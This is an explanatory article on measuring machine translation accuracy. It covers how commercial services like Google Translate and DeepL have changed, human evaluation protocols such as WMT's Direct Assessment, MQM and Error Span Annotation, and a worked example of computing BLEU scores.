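# Machine translation accuracy: how it is measured and how commercial services have changed

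## What does it mean to measure the accuracy of a translation service?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Most people use it through a few commercial services, chiefly Google Translate (launched in 2006), Microsoft Translator, and DeepL, which is made by a German company of the same name. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, by the Google executive Yao (2026), reports that more than 1 billion people use Google to translate each month, and that they translate about 1 trillion words. The companies replace the software behind these services without publishing version numbers, so anyone who wants to know whether the services have become more accurate must test them independently or rely on the companies' own reports.

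The source is the original text, and the target language is the language the reader wants it in. A language pair has a direction, so English to Japanese and Japanese to English are two pairs, and a service can do well on one and poorly on the other. Evaluators cut a text into segments, usually sentences or paragraphs, and score each one. A test set is a fixed collection of source segments. Most test sets also contain a reference translation, a human translator's version that evaluators compare with the machine's output.

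Test sets are tiny compared with the traffic they represent. A set of 2,000 sentences of 25 words each contains 50,000 words, or one for every 20 million that people translate with Google in a month. A score therefore holds for one language pair and one kind of text, on the day someone collected the output. It may be a poor guide to accuracy in other language pairs.

### Why there is no answer key

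The French sentence *Le médecin n'a pas écarté une opération* can be correctly translated as "The doctor has not ruled out an operation" or "The doctor did not rule out surgery". Both verb forms are correct because the French past tense covers both English ones. Choosing between *doctor* and *physician*, between *has not*, *hasn't* and *did not*, and between *an operation* and *surgery* gives twelve correct versions, all with the same word order. A thirty-word sentence can have thousands.

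Professionals do not agree on one version either. In *Quality expectations of machine translation*, Andy Way, a machine translation researcher at Dublin City University, cites a 2013 study by de Almeida of the changes people made to documents translated from English into French and Spanish. Only about half of the changes corrected language errors or mistranslations. The rest swapped one acceptable word for another, added words, reordered phrases or altered punctuation.

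Accuracy in translation can mean several things, unlike in a spelling test, where it is the percentage of right answers. If someone reports that a service is "90% accurate", the figure may be the average score judges gave on a scale, the share of sentences they found acceptable, or something else. A service can improve on one of these measures but not on another.

The use of the translation matters too. Way argues that evaluators should consider what a text is for and how long people will need it, instead of holding every translation to the single standard of a "perfect" human translation. A tourist who wants the gist of a hotel review can tolerate errors that would be dangerous in a drug leaflet. For the leaflet, a publisher would pay for post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's output.

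### Adequacy and fluency

Evaluators have long split translation quality into adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how well the translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency is how well it reads in the target language.

The practice of scoring a translation's readability and faithfulness separately goes back at least to the 1966 report of ALPAC, a committee that assessed machine translation for the US government. According to Way, two groups of 18 English speakers judged three human and three machine translations from Russian. One group knew only English, while the other could also read scientific Russian well. They scored "intelligibility" on a nine-point scale and "informativeness", also called fidelity, on a ten-point scale. Later studies renamed these qualities fluency and adequacy and mostly cut the scales to four or five points, because people cannot reliably tell ten grades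 apart and agree more often when there are fewer.

For decades, the distinction between accuracy and readability mattered little in practice, because readers could spot a bad translation by its bad English. The ALPAC scores for the two qualities correlated considerably, and a 1994 textbook by Arnold and colleagues called accuracy scores the less interesting of the two because a sentence that read well was normally also right.

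Fluency is no longer a safe sign of accuracy. Suppose a service renders the French sentence above as "The doctor has ruled out an operation." The English is perfect, but the meaning is the opposite of the original. "The doctor not has excluded operation" is ugly, but a patient could still get the correct meaning from it. Way warned that neural systems, which came into wide use from 2016, can produce flawless sentences that do not translate the source at all, and that a hurried proofreader may accept them. Most users of these services cannot read the source, so they have no way to notice such errors.

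A judge who sees only the output can rate its fluency, but needs the source, or at least a trustworthy reference translation, to rate its adequacy. A study in which people are only asked which version sounds better may therefore largely measure fluency.

### People or programs

Evaluators measure translation accuracy in two ways. Either people read translations and score them, rank them or mark their errors, or a program called an automatic metric computes a score.

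Human judgement is the more direct method, but Way describes it as "slow, expensive and inconsistent". If a judge needs one minute per segment, comparing four services on 2,000 segments takes about 133 hours for one opinion on each translation. The judges should know both languages well, and such people are scarce for many language pairs. Judges also disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier scores, so a careful study collects several opinions on each translation. A rating on a scale gives a translation company little information about how much post-editing remains, which is what the company pays for.

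Automatic metrics are quick to run once the test set exists, so a researcher can score a dozen systems in an afternoon and repeat the test later. The earliest came from speech recognition, where engineers counted how many words of a transcript were right and in the right place. That works for speech because there is more or less one correct transcript, but a sentence can have many correct translations. In the early 2000s, researchers introduced translation metrics that give credit for overlap with a reference translation. The best known is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words in the output also occur in the reference.

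BLEU and similar metrics ignore the source text, as Way points out. Sentences have many good translations, but most test sets supply only one reference for each, so a correct output with different wording loses points. References also contain mistakes, so a system can lose points for a correct translation.

Newer metrics are designed to avoid some of these problems. Trained metrics are neural networks that learn to predict the scores human judges would give. Some need no reference translation and use only the source and the translation, an approach called quality estimation. Most recently, researchers have begun to prompt large language models to find errors or assign a score. All of these metrics still depend on people, because the usual argument for trusting a metric is that it agrees with human judges.

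### What the services run on

Commercial translation has gone through three generations of technology. Google Translate started in 2006 with a statistical system, which used large collections of existing translations to estimate which target phrases were likely to match each source phrase. It combined these estimates with a second model, which recorded how often words and short phrases occur together in the target language, and picked the most likely combination. In 2016 Google moved to neural networks, which learn from pairs of translated sentences and produce the output word by word, using the whole source sentence as context. The latest systems use large language models, which are much larger networks that developers train on general text in many languages and then prompt or adapt to translate, often a paragraph at a time. The companies' announcements are weak evidence of how much each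 change improved the output.

In late 2026 Google Translate runs on more than one of these generations at once. In December 2025 Google began using its Gemini large language models to translate written text in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 of the almost 250 languages the service covers. Around the same time, users began to see a menu in the app for choosing a model. Li, in *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*, described a default "Advanced" setting that worked only in select languages. Text translation outside the United States and India stayed on the "classic" model until mid-September 2026, when 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, found that the Android app in Japan had started to offer a choice between Gemini and the classic model. The website and the iPhone app there did not.

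Speech is another separate case. In June 2026 Google added a dedicated audio model to the app, which it described in *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. By 2 December live speech translation was moving to Gemini 4, Blake (2026) reported in *Google Translate Just Got Faster on iPhone With Gemini 4*.

Software developers use the same companies' services through a programming interface, or API, which lets their programs send text and receive translations. The documentation for these APIs is clearer. According to Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings*, customers of the basic API get the standard neural model, while customers of the advanced one can choose between that model and a specialised "Translation LLM".

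Azure Translator, Microsoft's translation API, still uses a neural model by default, but customers can select a large language model such as GPT-5.4 instead, according to Microsoft (2026). That option appeared as a preview in November 2025 and became generally available in June 2026. It requires a different kind of account, and Microsoft charges for it by the token (a word fragment that language models process) and for neural translation by the character. Microsoft advises customers to keep high-volume routine traffic on the neural model. The free Bing Translator site and the phone app probably use the neural model too, but this is an inference from Microsoft's description of Azure Translator as the service that powers many of its products.

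DeepL has gone furthest in adopting large language models. It released its first translation model built on one in July 2024 (Lazzaro, 2024, *DeepL, long a leader in translation tech, finally embraces LLMs*). For two years it offered this "next-generation" model alongside an older neural network that it called "classic". In mid-2026 it withdrew the classic model from all platforms, and it now runs translation on its own large language models.

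### Why change is hard to see

Outsiders have trouble even finding out when these services change. DeepL is unusually frank about this. In an FAQ on the end of its classic model, it "reserves the right to quietly change" which model answers a request, so long as it thinks users benefit on balance. The same FAQ lists upgrades to the next-generation model in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, with another planned for June 2026. None of the three completed upgrades appears in DeepL's *Changelog* for developers, which does record new languages, file formats and a fix to how DeepL counted characters for billing.

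Google and Microsoft publish even less about their neural models. The entries in Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes* run from November 2016 to February 2026, and only one, from October 2017, reports better quality in the existing neural models. It covers translation between English and French and from English into German and Spanish. Microsoft lists no such update between February 2024 and June 2026. The companies probably treat quality updates as maintenance that needs no notice, so the models may have improved without an announcement. In August 2025 Google credited Gemini models with "huge strides in translation quality" in Translate, its consumer service, four months before it announced Gemini text translation as something new. Outsiders cannot tell which translations already came from Gemini that summer.

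Researchers also cannot test old releases. Google removed its statistical model from the API in August 2021, and a program that requests that model by name now gets a neural translation instead. DeepL's API customers choose speed or quality, and DeepL picks the model. In 2026 it replaced the classic model behind the "speed" setting with a newer one, and old code kept working. This is convenient for customers, but a researcher who reruns the script of a 2019 experiment will get results from a different system without warning.

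The last difficulty is that one brand name can cover several systems on the same day. For part of 2017, Google's API had two web addresses, and only the newer one gave access to neural translation. In December 2025, Google announced a Gemini upgrade for both Search and Translate. heise's *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool* reported that a first test found the upgrade on the Translate website but not yet in Search. The DeepL case is probably the most troublesome for research. In early 2026, API requests that specified no model went to the classic network, by then more than two years old, while paying users of the website could select the latest model. A researcher who tested the API with its default settings that March and labelled the result "DeepL, 2026" would have measured a system from 2024 or earlier.

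Researchers run a test set through a service and store the output, called a snapshot, with the date. Careful researchers also record the language pair, the country, the model setting, and whether the text went through the website, the app or the API. Without a snapshot, nobody can later reconstruct what the service would have produced on that date.

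## How do human judges score translations?

Most of the methods people use to judge machine translations come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Each year its organisers collect new source texts, invite research teams to translate them, and add the output of public translation services under anonymous labels such as ONLINE-B. People then judge the translations. In the first campaign, in 2006, the participating researchers scored adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. The organisers have replaced their main method at least four times since.

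### Relative ranking

From 2008 to 2016, WMT used relative ranking. A judge saw one source segment with several competing translations, usually five, and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking of five translations gave ten pairwise results (the first beat the second, the first beat the third, and so on), and the organisers combined thousands of these into an overall ranking of the systems.

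Judges who rank translations don't have to decide what a 3 out of 5 means, but they can still disagree. For the French sentence about the doctor who has not ruled out an operation, any careful judge will put "The doctor did not rule out surgery" first. For second place, one judge may choose the fluent but wrong "The doctor has ruled out an operation" and another the clumsy "The doctor not has excluded operation", and the ranking doesn't show why.

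Professional translators disagree on real texts too. In *Discourse Dependency* (2026), four professionals ranked sets of four English-to-Korean translations, with two working independently on each segment. Their agreement averaged 0.37 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Leaving ties aside, this means the two translators put about 68 of every 100 pairs of translations in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. The researchers had picked documents on which the translations differed most, which should have made ranking them easier.

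Judges agree more when they compare two translations at a time on a stated criterion. In *FiRE* (2026), three annotators compared Chinese translations from six systems, including DeepL, in all 15 possible pairs. Their agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 on kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement expected by chance. According to *FiRE*, judges agree more on comparisons because choosing the better of two translations takes less thought than giving one an absolute score.

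A more basic drawback of ranking, for anyone tracking a service over time, is that it shows which translation is better but not how good either one is. If every system improved by the same amount between two years, the ranking would stay the same. Results also depend on the competition, because a system compared mostly with strong rivals will lose more often. Researchers corrected for this with statistical models such as TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to rate players of online games. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) object in *Contrastive ESA* that the resulting scores are hard to interpret, whereas anyone can understand a plain average.

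### Direct Assessment

In 2017 WMT switched to Direct Assessment, in which a judge sees one translation and scores it from 0 to 100 for how well it conveys the meaning. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) attributes the change to two earlier results. In 2013 Yvette Graham and colleagues found that judges were more consistent on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one. In 2016 the WMT organisers found that fluency scores closely followed adequacy scores, so they kept only adequacy.

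Some judges are strict and others generous, so WMT also published standardised scores, called z-scores. The organisers subtract the judge's average from each score and divide the result by the judge's standard deviation, which measures how widely that judge's scores spread. If one judge averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 and another averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, an 85 from the first and a 70 from the second both become +0.5. Direct Assessment puts every translation on an absolute scale, so researchers have also used it to compare systems from different years.

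Its main weakness was largely the choice of judges. WMT had a small budget and relied on crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, to judge translations into English. They compared the output with a reference translation instead of the source. Researchers and translators judged translations out of English against the source. Freitag and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Castilho and others in which crowd workers accepted subtle errors more readily than professional translators did. A worker who skims could give "The doctor has ruled out an operation" 90 points, since only one word is missing. This mattered less when machine output was poor and the mistakes were obvious. By 2020 the best systems were so close in quality that careless scores could hide the differences between them.

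### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), judges find errors instead of giving a score. Two EU research projects developed MQM between 2012 and 2018 as a general framework in which each user picks the relevant error types and sets the weights. Freitag and colleagues at Google developed the version that machine translation researchers now usually use.

In their version, a professional translator reads the whole document next to its source and highlights the errors. The translator labels each with a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, or local conventions such as date formats) and a severity. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste. The translator marks at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst if there are more. If a segment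 is too garbled to pick out individual errors, the translator labels all of it a non-translation.

A formula then turns the marks into penalty points, so a lower score is better:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (the whole segment) | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment scores between 0 and 25. The researchers average over annotators and then over segments.

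Suppose a translator checks ten segments from an old release of a service and finds 3 major and 6 minor errors. That makes 3 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 21 points, or 2.1 per segment. In the new release's translation of the same segments, the translator finds 1 major error, 8 minor ones and 2 minor punctuation errors. That makes 5 + 8 + 0.2 = 13.2 points, or 1.32 per segment. The new release has the better (lower) score, although it contains eleven errors and the old one nine.

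This result depends on the weights. If major and minor errors counted the same, the old release would do slightly better, scoring 0.90 against 0.92 for the new one. Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and recalculated the rankings on many random samples of their data. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. The general MQM standard recommends 10, which would widen the gap to 3.6 for the old release against 1.82 for the new one. Punctuation errors carry little weight because most involve spacing or quotation marks, which software can fix, but a missing comma that changes the meaning still counts as major.

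The formula can give a dangerous translation a better score than a clumsy one. "The doctor has ruled out an operation" contains one major error and gets 5 penalty points. "The doctor not has excluded operation" has bad word order and a missing article, and gets 10 if the annotator marks both as major. Some versions of MQM have a "critical" severity for such cases, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical often depends on the context. That is reasonable for news, the kind of text they tested, but someone choosing a service for medical leaflets would probably want the category included.

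### How far expert judges changed the rankings

Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-judge translations from WMT's 2020 campaign to see how much the judging mattered. They used 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, with ten translations of each, some by humans. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and three of them judged each segment. The original campaign had used 100 researchers and translators for German and 115 crowd workers for Chinese. After quality checks, it had fewer than one score per segment on average.

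The table shows what happened in English to German. "Human A", "B" and "P" are three human translations, and the rest are machine systems.

| Translation | Place in WMT 2020 | Place by expert MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 6 | 2.33 |
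| Tencent | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 2.45 |
| ONLINE-B | 5 | 9 | 2.48 |
| ONLINE-A | 8 | 10 | 2.99 |

In the experts' ranking for German, one human translation rose from last place to third, and the public service ONLINE-B fell from fifth to ninth. From Chinese to English, crowd workers had scored one human translation and ranked it last of nine. The experts ranked it ahead of all eight machine systems, and ONLINE-B fell from fifth to last. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, calculated from the published scores, is 0.43 for German and about zero for Chinese, or 0.36 for Chinese without the human translation. Most automatic metrics matched the expert ranking better than WMT's own human scores did.

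Both the method and the judges changed in this comparison, so we can't tell which one changed the rankings. Freitag and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which crowd workers and professionals scored the same ten German translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd workers' scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. The professionals' scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide, and they scored all three human translations highest, so much of the improvement came from using professional judges.

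*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of English-to-Russian translation, concludes that the annotators' qualifications and the time they spend affect the outcome "potentially more than the protocol itself". The study covers only one language pair, but it means that a headline such as "judges preferred service X" is hard to interpret without knowing who the judges were.

### Error Span Annotation

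Expert MQM is hard to organise for many languages at once because annotators have to learn a two-level list of error types and some languages have few professional translators. Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the list but keeps the most useful step, in which the judge highlights each error and marks it minor or major. The judge then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Annotators saw a scale on which 0 meant nonsense, 33 flawed, 66 good with small issues, and 100 perfect. *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024) reports that WMT used ESA for its main human evaluation that year.

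The highlighting is meant to make the final score more reliable than a Direct Assessment score, because the judge has just gone through the errors. But no formula converts the errors into a score, so two judges who mark the same single error in the sentence about the doctor can still give it 20 and 60.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe in detail the largest use of ordinary ESA. They used it for 14 language pairs and kept MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Judges saw each segment, usually a paragraph of around 100 words, within its document. For speech, they watched the original video. Each translated segment received two annotations, and the judges worked in sessions of about an hour.

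Judges in the campaign made nearly 106,000 annotations, about 400 per system in each language pair. They spent between 23 seconds per segment (English to Ukrainian) and 101 seconds (English to Italian), which comes to roughly 2,100 hours of work in total.

Error marking also misses some qualities of a translation. The literary texts got the highest scores in that campaign, which surprised the organisers. One of their explanations is that a judge looking for errors will give a high score to a translation without mistakes even if it has lost the author's voice. The other is that the organisers had picked especially difficult texts for news, speech and social media, but had too few stories to do the same for fiction.

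### How far judges agree

The WMT25 organisers gave all annotators of a language pair the same set of segments and computed the Pearson correlation between their scores. The correlation is 1 when two judges' scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.17 for English to Maasai (a language of Kenya and Tanzania), 0.28 for English to Japanese, and 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. The middle of the range was about 0.5. English to Czech and Czech to German have no figure because each had only one annotator.

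Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one judge's scores that another judge's scores account for, which is about 8% for Japanese and 92% for Egyptian Arabic. Even the Arabic figure does not mean that the judges gave the same scores, because the Pearson correlation is not affected by one judge being consistently stricter. If one judge always gives 20 points less than another, their correlation is still perfect.

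Judges' scores can correlate poorly because the judges are careless or because the translations are too similar in quality. If nearly all translations of a test set are good, or nearly all are bad, small personal differences between judges make up most of the variation in scores. This may explain part of the Maasai result, since even the best system there averaged only 11.5 points out of 100. It can't fully explain every case, because Japanese and Arabic judges marked similar numbers of errors, 1.2 and 1.7 per segment, but ended up at opposite ends of the table. Across all language pairs, Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the number of errors nor the speed of work predicted agreement.

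High agreement does not prove that the judges were careful, either. The Arabic figure comes from three judges. The two judges for English to Ukrainian reached an agreement of 0.64 while spending 0.3 seconds per source word. That is 200 words a minute, an ordinary pace for reading one text silently, but they had to read two texts and mark the errors.

Noisy scores are still useful for comparing systems, because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose a single score is typically off by 20 points in either direction. The average of the 378 annotations that each English-to-Japanese system received would then be off by about 20 ÷ √378, or one point, so a gap of three points or more between two services would be unlikely to arise by chance. Adding judges does not remove errors that they all make, such as overlooking wrong medical terms.

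Because agreement is low, little can be read into the score of any one segment. An average of 90 for one language pair and 82 for another may reflect different judges, source texts or competitors, and Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing such scores directly. The averages also don't estimate how accurate a service is on everyday text, because the organisers chose hard documents and had people judge only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most.

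### Contrastive ESA

For 2026, WMT went back to showing several translations at once, but kept absolute scores. In contrastive ESA, the judge sees competing translations of a document side by side, marks the errors in each, and gives each its own score from 0 to 100. Zouhar and colleagues, who include several WMT organisers, designed the method. They expected that the judge would read the source only once, that finding an error in one translation would make errors in the others easier to spot, and that seeing the range of possible translations would help the judge score each one objectively.

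They also limited scores to steps of 5 and gave each band a description. A translation scoring between 65 and 80, for instance, has minor inaccuracies and needs light proofreading, while one at 20 or below needs complete retranslation. Judges can go back and change earlier scores, which helps when they notice a recurring problem late.

The team ran two experiments in which professional translators scored translations of 97 English-to-Japanese segments from WMT25, one of the language pairs on which judges had agreed least. The smaller experiment compared ordinary ESA with the new guidelines and scale, showing one translation at a time. The larger one used the new guidelines throughout and varied the number of translations on the screen from one to four. In the table, the gap between judges is the average difference between two people's scores for the same translation, and the gap with oneself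 is the difference when one person scores the same translation twice.

| Experiment | Method | Seconds per segment | Gap between judges | Gap with oneself | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Ordinary ESA | 151.0 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Smaller | New guidelines, one translation | 167.3 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Larger | One translation | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Larger | Two side by side | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
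| Larger | Three side by side | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Larger | Four side by side | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations side by side, and state that this saves up to 31% of the cost of ordinary ESA. They use time as a stand-in for cost, and the 31% is a drop from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, both measured with the new method. With one translation, the new guidelines were 11% slower than ordinary ESA. No single experiment has timed three side-by-side translations against ordinary ESA, but if both ratios carried over, the time saved would be about a quarter.

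The evidence for better agreement is firmer. The gap between judges shrank by 2.5 points with the new guidelines, and by another 3 points when judges saw three translations instead of one. But judges were no more consistent with themselves. They also marked fewer errors with three translations (1.5 per segment) than with one (1.9), so part of the time saved may come from less thorough marking. A translation scored only about half a point lower when shown beside a stronger one, and its position on the screen made very little difference.

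The same stored translations from ONLINE-B averaged 72.4 when judges saw them alone, 78.6 in pairs and 76.0 in threes. A reader who took the first figure from one year's report and the second from the next would wrongly conclude that the service had gained six points. The ranking of the systems also changed, with the professional human translation placing fifth of ten when judges saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

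For WMT26 (2026), the organisers planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, whereas in 2025 automatic metrics had decided which systems people judged. They planned to use "dynamic sampling", in which the scores so far influence what judges see next. They also attached instructions to the source texts, such as a required level of formality, and counted a failure to follow them as a translation error. A translation service that accepts only text may therefore lose points even if its translation is accurate. Judges saw three translations on the screen, according to the instructions for WMT26's automatic scoring task.

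*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores that the organisers released, which covered 383 annotators, 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors. The researchers had entered their own system, a collection of translations picked from the output of seven models, and its rank depended on how they averaged the scores. It scored 75.8 and ranked 13th of 44 systems when they averaged over all segments, but scored 67.4 and ranked 20th when they averaged within each document first. It fell because its translations were weakest on spoken texts, which made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Judges scored each spoken document as a single item, while a software document could contribute up to 37. Translations that humans had post-edited rose from eighth place to second with document averaging. As of early September 2026, the released data did not show which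 average the official ranking would use.

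## How does BLEU score a translation against a reference?

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") at IBM as a quick stand-in for human judges. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped, but a human evaluation could take weeks or months. BLEU's central assumption is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

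### The original evidence

The IBM team tested BLEU on Chinese news stories translated into English by three commercial systems and two people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers rated the translations of 50 sentences from 1 to 5 for readability and fluency. Ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated the same translations. The five BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

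These correlations are less impressive than they look because each rests on only five data points. The machines scored 5.3, 8.3 and 9.3, while the two people scored 19.3 and 25.7. The gap was so wide that almost any measure able to distinguish human translation from the machine translation of 2002 would have produced a high correlation. The Chinese speakers also saw no reliable difference between the two human translations, although their BLEU scores differed by more than six points. Papineni and colleagues suggested that these judges had paid more attention to meaning than to fluency. Later studies with more systems found much weaker agreement between BLEU and human judges.

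### The calculation, step by step

Suppose the reference translation is "the committee approved the new budget on monday", in lower case to keep the counting simple. Two services produce these translations:

- Output A: "the committee approved the new budget on tuesday"
- Output B: "on monday the panel passed the new budget"

Output B is a fair translation in different words. Output A gets the day wrong.

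BLEU first compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from 1 to 4, it calculates the n-gram precision, which is the fraction of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A match counts wherever it appears, so "on monday" can be at either end of the sentence.

BLEU credits a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This rule, called clipping, prevents a system from scoring well by repeating common words. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of an output consisting of "the" seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as a reference. Without clipping, the precision would be 7/7, but "the" occurs only twice in the reference, so the precision is 2/7. Clipping doesn't affect the budget sentence, because "the" occurs twice in the reference and twice in each output.

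| N-gram length | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| 2 words | 6/7 | 3/7 |
| 3 words | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 words | 4/5 | 0/5 |

The program then multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root, which gives their geometric mean. Papineni and colleagues chose this because precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer, so the single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average. They stopped at four words because scores agreed best with their English-speaking judges at that length, although three and five did about as well.

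Precision alone would favour outputs that leave things out. The usual remedy is to measure recall too, meaning the share of the reference that the output reproduces. With several references, however, recall would reward an output like "I always invariably perpetually do" for including every translator's choice of adverb. BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead. If c is the length of the output in words and r the length of the reference, the penalty BP is

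BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

When the lengths are equal, exp(0) is 1 and there is no penalty. An output that is too long needs none, because the extra words already lower its precisions. The full formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions. This gives a number between 0 and 1, which researchers usually multiply by 100.

For Output A, the product is 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.5. The fourth root of 0.5 is 0.841, and the output is as long as the reference, so it scores 84.1. Output B has no matching run of four words, so its product and score are both 0.

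So the translation with the wrong day scores 84.1, while the correct paraphrase scores 0. A third service that left out the day ("the committee approved the new budget") would have perfect precisions but a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 8/6), or 0.717. It would score 71.7, which is also below the translation with the wrong day.

### Smoothing and single sentences

A zero for Output B is too harsh, since six of its eight words match. Programs therefore often use smoothing, which replaces a count of zero with a small positive number. The usual program for computing BLEU is SacreBLEU, which is free and produces the official WMT scores. By default, SacreBLEU's *bleu.py* replaces the first zero count with a half, the next with a quarter, and so on. Output B's last precision becomes 0.5/5, or 0.1. The product of the precisions is then 6/8 × 3/7 × 1/6 × 1/10 = 0.00536, and the score is 27.1.

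The value of one half is arbitrary. SacreBLEU has two other smoothing methods, and with their default settings Output B scores 18.1 or 36.6. Output A scores 84.1 with the default method and with one of the alternatives, because it has no zero counts to replace.

Single-sentence scores also depend heavily on where an error falls. The wrong word in Output A comes last, so it keeps only four n-grams from matching, one of each length. In "the committee approved the old budget on monday", the one wrong word is in the middle and keeps ten n-grams from matching, which lowers the score from 84.1 to 50.0.

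Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, measured how often BLEU ranked two systems' translations of the same sentence in the same order as human judges did. For translation into English, BLEU agreed with the judges on about 58 of every 100 pairs without smoothing (Kendall's tau 0.165) and 61 with the smoothing method that SacreBLEU now uses by default (tau 0.224). Chance agreement would be 50, and the best of the seven methods they tried reached 62.

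Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets, not single sentences. They expected a fluent phrase such as "East Asian economy" to lose points whenever the references had "economy of East Asia". They argued that such mismatches affect all systems alike and cancel out over a large test set, provided the references come from translators with different styles. This is reasonable for random differences in wording, but it doesn't hold if one kind of system paraphrases more than another.

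### Pooling over the test set

A published BLEU score is normally calculated over all segments together rather than averaged from sentence scores. The program adds up the matching n-grams and the total n-grams across the segments, then applies the formula once. It also pools the lengths for the brevity penalty, so one short sentence lowers the score only slightly.

If Outputs A and B made up a two-segment test set, the pooled precisions would be 13/16, 9/14, 6/12 and 4/10, and the score would be 56.9. The average of their two unsmoothed scores is 42.0. Pooling avoids zero scores because any sizeable test set contains some four-word matches.

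Pooling n-gram counts across a test set gives long segments more weight, because they contain more n-grams. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) argues that researchers should average the sentence scores instead. It reports that, for 492 sets of translations from WMT's 2023 data, the averages agreed with human judges far better than pooled scores did.

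Part of this result looks like a programming error. As a check, Cavalin and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from each test set, computed pooled BLEU on each and averaged the results. That average should nearly equal the ordinary pooled score. In an example in SacreBLEU's documentation, the two figures are 22.669 and 22.675. In Cavalin and colleagues' data, however, the correlation between the two was only 0.53, and the ordinary pooled scores behaved as if they came from a single sentence. Chen and Cherry had found a much smaller advantage for averaging sentence scores. For translation into English, averaging had a correlation with human scores of about 0.76, against 0.72 for pooling.

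Pooled scores are uncertain too. Papineni and colleagues split their test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences, and the best machine system's score averaged 9.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0 across blocks. The uncertainty is smaller on larger test sets. For WMT's 2017 English-to-German test, which has about 61,000 words in the reference, the SacreBLEU documentation gives margins of roughly 0.6 points either way. The commercial service ONLINE-B scored 26.7 on that test and a research system scored 26.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

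### What more references change

With several references, an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them, and the program uses the reference closest in length for the brevity penalty. Suppose a second translator had written "on monday the panel approved the new budget". Output B would match on 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and its score would rise from 27.1 to 50.0. Output A would stay at 84.1, since neither translator wrote "tuesday", so it would still score higher than B even though B is the better translation.

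Scores therefore rise with the number of references, even when the translation stays the same. In the IBM experiment, one human translator scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found the same effect with a commercial service: ONLINE-B's English-to-Finnish output from 2017 scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. A three-point gain in a service's score between two years may mean nothing unless both scores used the same number of references.

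Papineni and colleagues thought one reference per segment was acceptable if the test set was large and the references came from several translators. When they picked one of four references at random for each story, the ranking of their five systems didn't change. Researchers have since disagreed about how much extra references help. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024), a small English-to-Czech study of segment scores, recommends spending the budget for references on a mix of quality and quantity, and avoiding poor references.

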